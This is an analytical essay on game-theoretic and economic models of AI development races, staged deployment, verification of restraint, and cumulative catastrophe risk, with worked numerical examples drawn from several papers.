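A modest reward for going first makes developers less likely to wait. If running the test also brought a head start worth 3, each developer would test 70% of the time, and the chance that nobody tested would fall to 9%. But if skipping the test and releasing to everyone brings a much larger head start, competition discourages testing.

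*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which three AI laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. By that formula, a laboratory that added a six-month stage on its own would cut its chance of winning from 33% to 24%. If all three added the stage, their chances would stay the same.

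### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to win a race. The paper is about AI, but its model fits any technology race in which the winner gains a large advantage. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A staged release is one way for a team to raise s, but it slows the team down.

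A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/m, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

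s = m ÷ (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster from this formula and from the corresponding ones for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Enmity | Range of capability (m) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
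| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Risk falls when capability varies more, because cutting safety then gives a team less of an advantage. More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. In every row, risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leading team keeps only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows.

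In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study states racing to use a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. Revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects in their model. One effect reduces risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which the danger comes from close rivals.

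### Does a shared catastrophe drop out of the decision?

It seems natural to expect that a large enough catastrophe would frighten everyone out of racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. The paper considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. The leader pays a cost I to deploy a technology worth V. The technology is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. The expected payoffs are

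leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. If S is below a half, leading is better whenever V is above I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], which does not depend on D.

For example, let I be 10, π be 80%, D be 200 and S be 0. A player prefers leading to following when V is above 12.5, but the leader expects a profit only when V is above 62.5, and the two players together expect a gain only when V is above 112.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the suicide region. If V is 30, the leader expects to lose 26 but deploys anyway, because a follower would expect to lose 40. If D rises to 2,000, the bottom of the region stays at 12.5 and the top rises to 512.5.

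A player who believes its own technology is safer than its rival's has even more reason to rush. Suppose it thinks its own is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. By its estimate, deploying first avoids an expected loss of 20, which is more than the deployment cost of 10, so it would deploy a product with no commercial value to keep its rival from going first.

The cancellation is algebraically correct, but Tan assumes the rival will race and so leaves out the possibility that both players hold back.

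A simpler game restores that possibility. Two firms compete for a prize of 10, which they split equally if both deploy. Each deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each firm loses C. When both deploy, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the risks are perfectly correlated and 19% if they are independent. The table shows a firm's expected payoff when C is 200.

| The firm's choice | The rival's choice | Perfectly correlated risks | Independent risks |
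|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Deploy | −15 | −33 |
| Hold back | Deploy | −20 | −20 |
| Deploy | Hold back | −10 | −10 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

With perfect correlation, a firm that expects its rival to deploy should deploy too, whatever C is, because it gains 5 and adds no risk, as Tan's argument implies. But if C is above 100, a firm that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back. Both racing and restraint are then stable, and both firms prefer restraint.

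With independent risks, a second deployment adds 9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A firm should deploy only if C is below about 56 when its rival deploys, or below 100 when its rival holds back. If C is above 100, neither firm deploys, whatever it expects the other to do.

If the correlation between the two is r, following a rival is worthwhile only when C, the size of the catastrophe, is below about 56 ÷ (1 − r). That limit is about 111 when r is 0.5 and 556 when r is 0.9. The size of the catastrophe is therefore irrelevant only when the correlation is perfect, although a high correlation can make it nearly irrelevant.

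A firm's best choice also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to deploy. With perfect correlation and C at 200, a firm should hold back unless it thinks that likelihood is at least 67%. With C at 1,000, the threshold rises to 95%. A bigger catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, unless the firm is certain its rival will deploy.

This weakens Tan's claim that "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of destroying everything, won't slow the race. If a disaster raised both firms' estimates of C from 50 to 200, restraint would become stable, though the firms would still need some way to move from both deploying to both holding back. Tan also discusses a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which finds that cooperation can be stable once the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that their game describes the time before a race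 starts. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether today's developers can still change one another's plans.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the paper's model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

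### Can a test survive in this game?

Now suppose each firm can release immediately or first run a test that catches 80% of harmful products and never gives a false alarm. The risks are perfectly correlated. If only one firm runs the test, the other takes the whole prize.

If both firms test, the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 2%, and each firm expects 4.6 − 0.02C. A firm that skips the test while its rival runs it expects 10 − 0.1C, so it gains more by skipping only if C is below 67.5. If C is larger, neither firm wants to be the first to drop the test. If C is 200, each firm expects to gain 0.6 if both test and to lose 15 if both skip.

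But a firm that is certain its rival will skip staging should skip it too, however large C is, because testing its own product can't reduce the risk once the rival has released one with the same fault. Staging can therefore collapse even when it is in every developer's interest, because each expects the others to abandon it.

### The case for racing and the case against it

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing, mostly thinking of the United States and China, assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who that is, and that other countries are racing or soon will be. If these assumptions hold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and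 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Supporters can add that delay postpones large benefits, such as cures for diseases. They can also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing development would also slow their work. This is a version of the argument for learning by use. And if AI starts to speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

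Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing increases several catastrophic risks that don't all depend on the same assumptions. AI could escape control, its owners could misuse it, or a country that feared losing could start a war to stop the winner. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the others. If the dangers are large enough, mutual racing is much worse than mutual restraint, and a country may not want to race even when its rival isn't racing.

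They accept that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they consider that assumption implausible and point out that a country's own behaviour affects what its rivals do. This seems right while rivals' plans are still open, but the argument would be weaker if a rival government had shown it would deploy regardless.

The same disagreement appears in debates about national regulation. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has opposed some rules, including ones on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites legal research on how fear of losing a "tech war" encourages arguments against stricter digital rules. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) makes this argument itself, claiming that Western firms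 divert engineers and money into compliance while Chinese firms have no comparable burden at home.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that competition and regulation are compatible. It points out that China has regulated AI since 2021, first recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes and generative AI. China's progress is good evidence that rules need not stop an industry from advancing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of long safety trials, because the 2023 rules on generative AI were mainly meant to control the content that models produce.

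The two-firm game helps show what a country would gain by requiring stages when its rival doesn't. With C at 200 and independent risks, holding back while the rival deploys improves the country's expected result by 13, from −33 to −20. With perfectly correlated risks, holding back worsens the expected result by 5. Staging alone therefore protects a country more when the dangers come from its own products, such as a badly secured system, than when they come from a fault shared by every country's technology.

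Countries that are behind don't always rush to deploy. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safer, and finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind holds off on deploying unless it catches up with the leader.

### Matching a rival's restraint

One developer slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that slows every developer. Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that is jointly best for them, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. If only one laboratory kept to that pace, the other two would slow down somewhat and the chance would fall to 57%,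 a reduction 27% as large as the one from the common rule.

Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger from its own speed and falls behind its rivals while it waits. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points.

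These numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would move at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The scenario is also about the speed of research, which a staged release slows only indirectly.

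Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. But each laboratory in that model chooses one speed for the whole period, so it can't respond if a rival breaks the pledge. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g as research and institutions improve, while firms can advance at any speed up to 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

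A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard rate λ is constant above the threshold. If firms base their choices on the current position, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Hazard rate | Stable outcomes | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing | below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | racing or restraint | 0.5 to 1 |
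| Above (1 − g)α | restraint, but not all-out racing | above 1 |

In this model, unlike Tan's, higher risk discourages racing. Faster safety progress also helps, because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. In the middle range, both firms prefer restraint but could end up either racing or holding back, as in the two-firm game. A promise to match the other's restraint, backed by a threat to race if it is broken, can keep both firms holding back.

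Under a matched commitment to staged deployment, each developer would keep its product at the current stage until the agreed evidence is available, provided its rivals do the same. This differs from an unconditional promise to be careful, which a developer could come to regret.

The leaders of several American AI companies publicly supported slower development in September 2026. Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Gan, but it is voluntary, sets no limit on the speed of development and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. So a developer can't use it to check whether its rivals are slowing down.

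### What rivals need to be able to see

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint in the middle range of risk is harder to sustain when each firm sees its rival's progress late, because a firm that breaks its commitment can build a lead before its rival notices. Firms must detect cheating sooner when the risk is lower. With a discount rate of 3 and the other values in the table's example, restraint survives a delay about seven times as long at a hazard rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

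This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to a rival's choice. Information about a rival's capability can set off a rush, but promises between developers can work if each can see whether the other is keeping them. An inspector could, in principle, confirm that a company is keeping to a deployment stage without revealing how good its technology is.

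Rivals could quickly notice a developer that skipped from a small pilot to general sale, because a public launch is easy to see. They would find it much harder to see a company using a more advanced system internally. Tan also warns that verification could fail near the end of a race. Verification eases the pressure to rush while everyone can see that nobody is close to deploying, but a developer that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe product.

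Verification is a further difficulty between countries. Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and that the United States sees no reason to limit its industry through international agreements. However, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that the major powers are starting to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. This agreement helps because restraint in the two-firm game requires both sides to believe that C is large, but it doesn't let either side verify what the other is doing.

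Some agreements may need less inspection because both sides gain from keeping them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, though, whether the pact prevents a race depends on how far apart the two countries are.

### Sharing bad news, costs and prizes

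Shared incident reports would help developers protect their customers by learning from each other's near misses. The reports are most useful when risks are highly correlated, which is also when a developer has the strongest selfish reason to share. If a developer discovers a fault that could cause a catastrophe, and a rival's product probably has the same fault, the developer is in danger until the rival knows. But the rival may suspect a trick to slow it down, so the report has to include enough detail for others to reproduce the problem. A developer may prefer to keep quiet about smaller harms that fall mainly on customers, to protect its reputation, so a legal duty to report would matter more for those harms.

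Sharing reports can also make free-riding worse, but developers could deal with this by splitting the cost of tests. If a test costs 12 and is worth 10 to each of two developers, neither would pay for it alone, but both would gain if each paid 6.

Liability affects the decision to deploy. In Tan's model, a developer's own loss from a catastrophe cancels out in the comparison with its rival, so a charge for unsafe deployment must cover both developers' losses. That makes the charge 2D, or 400 in the earlier example, and harm to anyone else would raise it. Tan proposes that developers deposit the money before deploying, but accepts that no company or government could afford the full amount for a global catastrophe.

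The penalty could be smaller if the developer were certain to lose the money. Under Tan's formula, developers lose it only if a deployment turns out to be unsafe, while under the accompanying proposal, anyone who deploys without an independent safety certificate loses it, whatever happens afterwards. A guaranteed penalty of 80 would deter an uncertified deployment as much as a 20% chance of losing 400. It would be easier to collect, but it would depend on the certifier being able to recognise a dangerous product.

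Another option is to reduce the prize for winning. Tan discusses windfall clauses, which are advance promises to share very large profits. In the earlier example, the race would stop at the socially best point if the follower received 44% of the value. In the two-firm game, if each firm were guaranteed half the prize whenever either firm deployed, neither would gain by following its rival. Holding back together would then be stable once C was above 50, instead of 100.

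Sharing the profits removes much of the reason to skip stages, but also the head start that can persuade a developer to run the first test. A windfall clause would work better if the developer that ran the test recovered its costs before anyone shared the profits.

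## Does slower deployment lower the total risk or move it to a later date?

Even if every developer agreed to go slowly, slower deployment would lower the chance of a catastrophe only if it removed some of the danger. Otherwise it would only delay the same danger. Adding up the risk over the technology's lifetime shows whether slower deployment reduces the risk or only delays it.

### Adding up the risk

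A hazard rate of 1% a year means that, if no catastrophe has happened yet, the chance of one in the next year is about 1%. Let H be the hazard rate summed over all the years up to date T. Then

probability of a catastrophe by T = 1 − e^(−H).

When H is small, the probability is almost equal to it. An H of 0.1 gives 9.5%, while an H of 1 gives 63%.

Suppose a technology has a hazard rate of 1% a year for 20 years after its release, until something safer replaces it. The table compares immediate release with two ten-year delays. In the last row, engineers use the delay to halve the hazard rate.

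| Probability of a catastrophe | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9.5% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Release in year 10, same hazard | 0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| Release in year 10, half the hazard | 0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

In year 20, the simple delay appears to have halved the risk, but by year 30 it has made no difference. The delay would have lowered the total risk if the safer replacement had been due in year 20 with or without it. People would then have used the dangerous technology for only ten years, and the total would have stayed at 9.5%.

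The formula also applies when nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous. If there is a 20% chance that it will eventually cause a catastrophe, the hazard rate falls as years pass without one and people become more confident that the technology is safe, and H never exceeds 0.22. But H measures only the chance of a catastrophe, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model slower adoption reduces its size.

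Some risks continue for as long as a situation lasts, and others come from changing it. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An asteroid strike is a continuing risk, because the cumulative chance of one grows with every year that people can't deflect asteroids. Switching on an AI system with unknown but immediate effects is a one-time risk. Waiting to switch it on doesn't make doing so safer unless something else improves in the meantime.

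### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose that bringing a technology into wide use carries a one-time 10% risk of catastrophe, and that this risk falls each year by 5% of its current value as defences improve. Until the technology is in wide use, the world faces another danger, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which the technology would remove. For example, a biological technology might be able to produce a terrible pathogen but would also end pandemics.

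In the first year, waiting cuts the one-time risk from 10% to 9.5%, a 5% reduction, and adds 0.1 percentage points of other risk. Counting only these risks, waiting lowers the total risk until the one-time risk reaches 2%, when a 5% reduction is also 0.1 points. That takes ln(5) ÷ 0.05, or about 32 years.

| Years of waiting | One-time risk at release | Risk while waiting | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
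| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 32 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |

Most of the benefit comes in the first 20 years, so a planner who is unsure of the exact numbers loses little by releasing somewhat earlier or later than year 32.

If defences don't improve, each year of waiting only adds risk, so releasing at once is best. Even with improving defences, releasing at once would be best if the other danger were large enough, for example 0.6% a year instead of 0.1%.

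This matters little unless the other danger is man-made. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have a less than one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. If the technology removed only this risk, waiting would be worthwhile for more than 160 years. A developer who argues for a fast release on safety grounds should be able to say which larger danger the technology would remove, and how.

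### Why limited use can be best when the risk is known

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. His 2023 working paper has a simple model in which nobody learns anything about the risk or can reduce it. Each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration.

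Society should keep using the AI until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ hazard rate.

Jones puts the left side at about 6 in the United States today, dividing a value of $250,000 for a year of life by consumption of about $40,000 per person. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The right side is 10, so society should use the AI until the left side reaches 10.

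How long that takes depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the hazard rate is 2%, the right side drops to 5. That is already below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

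Jones's result supports limiting total use of the AI, but not slowing the pace of use. In the model, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and "years" measure how much society uses the AI. Spreading 4.5 years' worth of use over 45 calendar years would therefore leave the risk at 4%.

In his second model, AI carries a one-time risk of catastrophe. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because people can get only so much satisfaction from consuming more. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the limit rises to 29%, because longer lives are "in the same units" as the lives a catastrophe would end.

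These limits compare using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until people can lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once no one can lower it further.

### What is delay worth by itself?

Delay has some value even if it doesn't reduce the risk, and this value can be measured in years of life. Suppose a release carries a one-time 10% risk of killing everyone, whenever it happens. Waiting a year then gives each person an average of a tenth of a year of extra life. People also lose an average of 90% of a year's benefits, because the release had a 90% chance of going well. The gain and the loss are equal if a year's benefits are worth 11% of a year of life. That is about two-thirds of a year's consumption if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, which is Jones's figure.

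If the benefits are smaller than that, another year of delay is always worthwhile, so society should never release the technology. If they are larger, society should release it immediately. As long as the risk and the yearly benefits stay the same, the extra years of life can therefore justify a permanent refusal but not a temporary delay.

The lives a technology would save are a reason not to delay it. Suppose the technology in the 32-year example would also halve the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. For a person alive today, a year of waiting would then add a 0.6% risk of dying and reduce the risk from the release by only 0.5 percentage points, so this person would want the technology immediately.

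Someone who also cares about future generations may disagree, because extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, would prevent those generations from existing. If extinction is ten times as bad as the death of everyone now alive, the ordinary deaths are equivalent to an extinction risk of only 0.05% a year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the one-time risk reaches 3%, after about 24 years. Jones's planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, but he acknowledges that many people don't.

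Small changes to a model can also alter the answer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an online post, applies Jones's approach to pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, its author found that some pause was best in certain cases.

### Can going faster be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually lowers total risk or leaves it unchanged. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. H is then the sum, over all levels of technology, of the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time society spends at that level.

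Suppose society spends 50 years at today's level, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and then 40 years at a more dangerous level, with a rate of 0.5% a year. After that, the risk disappears. The total hazard, H, is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the chance of a catastrophe is 22%. The chance would be 12% if progress were twice as fast and 39% if it were half as fast. Stopping at today's level would avoid the dangerous period, but the hazard of 0.1% a year would continue indefinitely, making a catastrophe certain eventually.

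If progress stopped and risk stayed at 0.1% a year, society would take 250 years to face as much total risk as in 90 years of continued progress. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

Their result also depends on there being a safer future to reach sooner. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. They admit that people have mostly asserted rather than defended the claim that today's danger is temporary, and they offer an economic reason to believe it.

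In their second model, society can give up some consumption to reduce the risk, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning dangerous production methods. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to A × x², where A is the most that society could consume and x is the share it does consume. If A doubles, cutting x by 29% keeps the hazard rate the same, and consumption still rises by 41%. Halving x keeps consumption the same and halves the hazard rate. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about survival, so a sensible planner eventually makes deeper cuts. The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

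Whether slower deployment lowers the total risk or only delays it depends on people noticing the danger and being able to respond. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that an advanced AI's values could become fixed before anyone realises that growth is making extinction more likely, and then the extra safety spending may never happen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a different lesson from earlier models of this kind, suggesting that because richer societies put more weight on safety, safety may deserve more attention than faster growth, other things being equal.

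Speed affects one-time risks differently. A reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online post about an earlier draft, brought up Bostrom's comparison of new technologies to balls drawn from an urn that may contain a black one, which stands for a catastrophic technology. Drawing faster means drawing the black ball sooner, but doesn't make drawing it more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree when the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way. If experiments are more dangerous when they overlap, going faster can raise the total risk.

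Suppose society takes T years to introduce a technology and faces a continuing hazard of 0.2% a year during that time. The change itself adds 0.8 ÷ T to the cumulative hazard H, because a rushed change is more dangerous. H is then 0.17 if the change takes five years, 0.10 if it takes ten, 0.08 if it takes 20 and 0.10 again if it takes 40, so an intermediate pace is safest. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes a similar conclusion from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer text, that the safest growth rate may be finite but is above zero as long as there is any continuing risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they add that this rate "may easily be high".

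Staged deployment usually slows one technology while others keep improving, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up or slowing down all technology together. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research.

They also give an example in which faster progress makes a catastrophe certain. Safety measures improve over time regardless of progress in other technology, so the hazard rate after t years is A ÷ (1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, H adds up to 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, H grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain.

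Holding back a dangerous technology lowers the total risk if defences against it improve in the meantime. The argument for speed is that those defences may have to come from the technology itself, or from the wealth it creates, in which case holding it back delays them too.

### Using the time to reduce the danger

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to allow a harmful technology to become safe over time. In this extension, harms are, if anything, harder to mitigate when people use the technology on a larger scale, which gives the regulator another reason to start with a small deployment.

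In the earlier speed-limit example, with a gain of 10, a loss of 90 and an 8% chance of harm, full use in both periods was worth 4 without learning or mitigation. Now suppose a harmful technology has a 50% chance of becoming safe before the second period, but only if use stays at or below 10% in the first. Limiting first-period use to 10% and then releasing to everyone is worth 0.2 + 6 = 6.2. Even if nobody ever finds out whether the technology was dangerous, the limit is better than full use in both periods if the chance of making it safe is above about 23%.

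Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, puts safety research into the hazard rate directly. The paper uses the same 18-month scenario as Gan's model of racing laboratories, but with a single laboratory. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, the hazard rate is

(continuing risk + one-time risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. At full speed, half of H comes from continuing risk and half from one-time risk, and the total chance of catastrophe is again 75%.

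The laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. At that allocation, about eight months of safety work halves every later hazard. Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces hazards. Gan chose the rate so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

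Gan then limits customers' losses to about two months' worth of normal service and looks for the policy that reduces risk the most.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay to any capability |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | none |
| About 15% of computing power on safety throughout | 58% | none |
| Most of the extra safety work early | 51% | none |
| Early safety work and slightly slower capability research | 50% | half a month |

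The last row assumes that customers can't use the computing power freed when capability research ends. If they can, slowing the research brings almost no further gain at this cost.

Nearly all of the reduction comes without any delay. Early safety work is effective because it protects against all the hazard that follows. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same early work cuts it to 14%. H falls by about 49% in both cases.

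Delay matters more if society is willing to give up much more. When customers can lose up to 69% of their normal service over the 18 months, moving their computing power to safety lowers the risk to 30%. Also slowing capability research lowers it to 21% or 15%, depending on whether customers can use the freed computing power, with delays of about three or five months. The slower pace gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. If they learned nothing in that time, slowing research would increase the risk, because society would spend longer at each dangerous level.

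Gan's largest assumption is that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger continues and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the chance of catastrophe is above 99% even when the laboratory keeps 15% of its computing power on safety. A policy that looks successful over 18 months could therefore leave most of the risk for later.

### Capability that builds up behind a slow release

A slow release may not slow the developer's research. The developer can keep improving the technology while the public uses an old version, then release several years of progress at once. If capability doubles every year, a developer that withholds its improvements for three years will release a product eight times as capable as the old one. Any small trial at the start tested a much weaker product, and neither users nor regulators have experience with the versions in between.

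Under Gan's growth assumptions, a year-long pause in capability research would delay a laboratory by only about five months if its computing power kept growing. Its computing power doubles every six months, which doubles its research capacity every 12. If it paused for the first 12 months, it would then need about 11 months to do the work that would have taken 18 without the pause, so it would finish around month 23 instead of month 18. Gan's 40% figure excludes this catch-up because it assumes that computing power stops growing during the pause.

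Gan notes that an early pause can lower the risk even if the laboratory learns nothing during it, because the laboratory then catches up quickly and spends less time at each dangerous level. But this assumes that one-time risks are the same at any speed. If they grow with the square of the speed, squeezing 18 months of steady progress into 11 raises them by about 60%.

The build-up is smaller if the developer depends on customers for money and data, because a limited release then slows its research too. A developer can also avoid much of the build-up by releasing each version in stages instead of holding several back.

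None of this covers the developer's own use of the technology. Suppose H is 0.10, of which 0.04 comes from work inside the laboratory. A staged release that halves the rest lowers H to 0.07. If the developer meanwhile runs more powerful systems internally and the risk from laboratory work rises to 0.07, H is back at 0.10. The attack on Hugging Face came from this kind of internal work. Rivals can also build more capable systems internally while a cautious developer waits.
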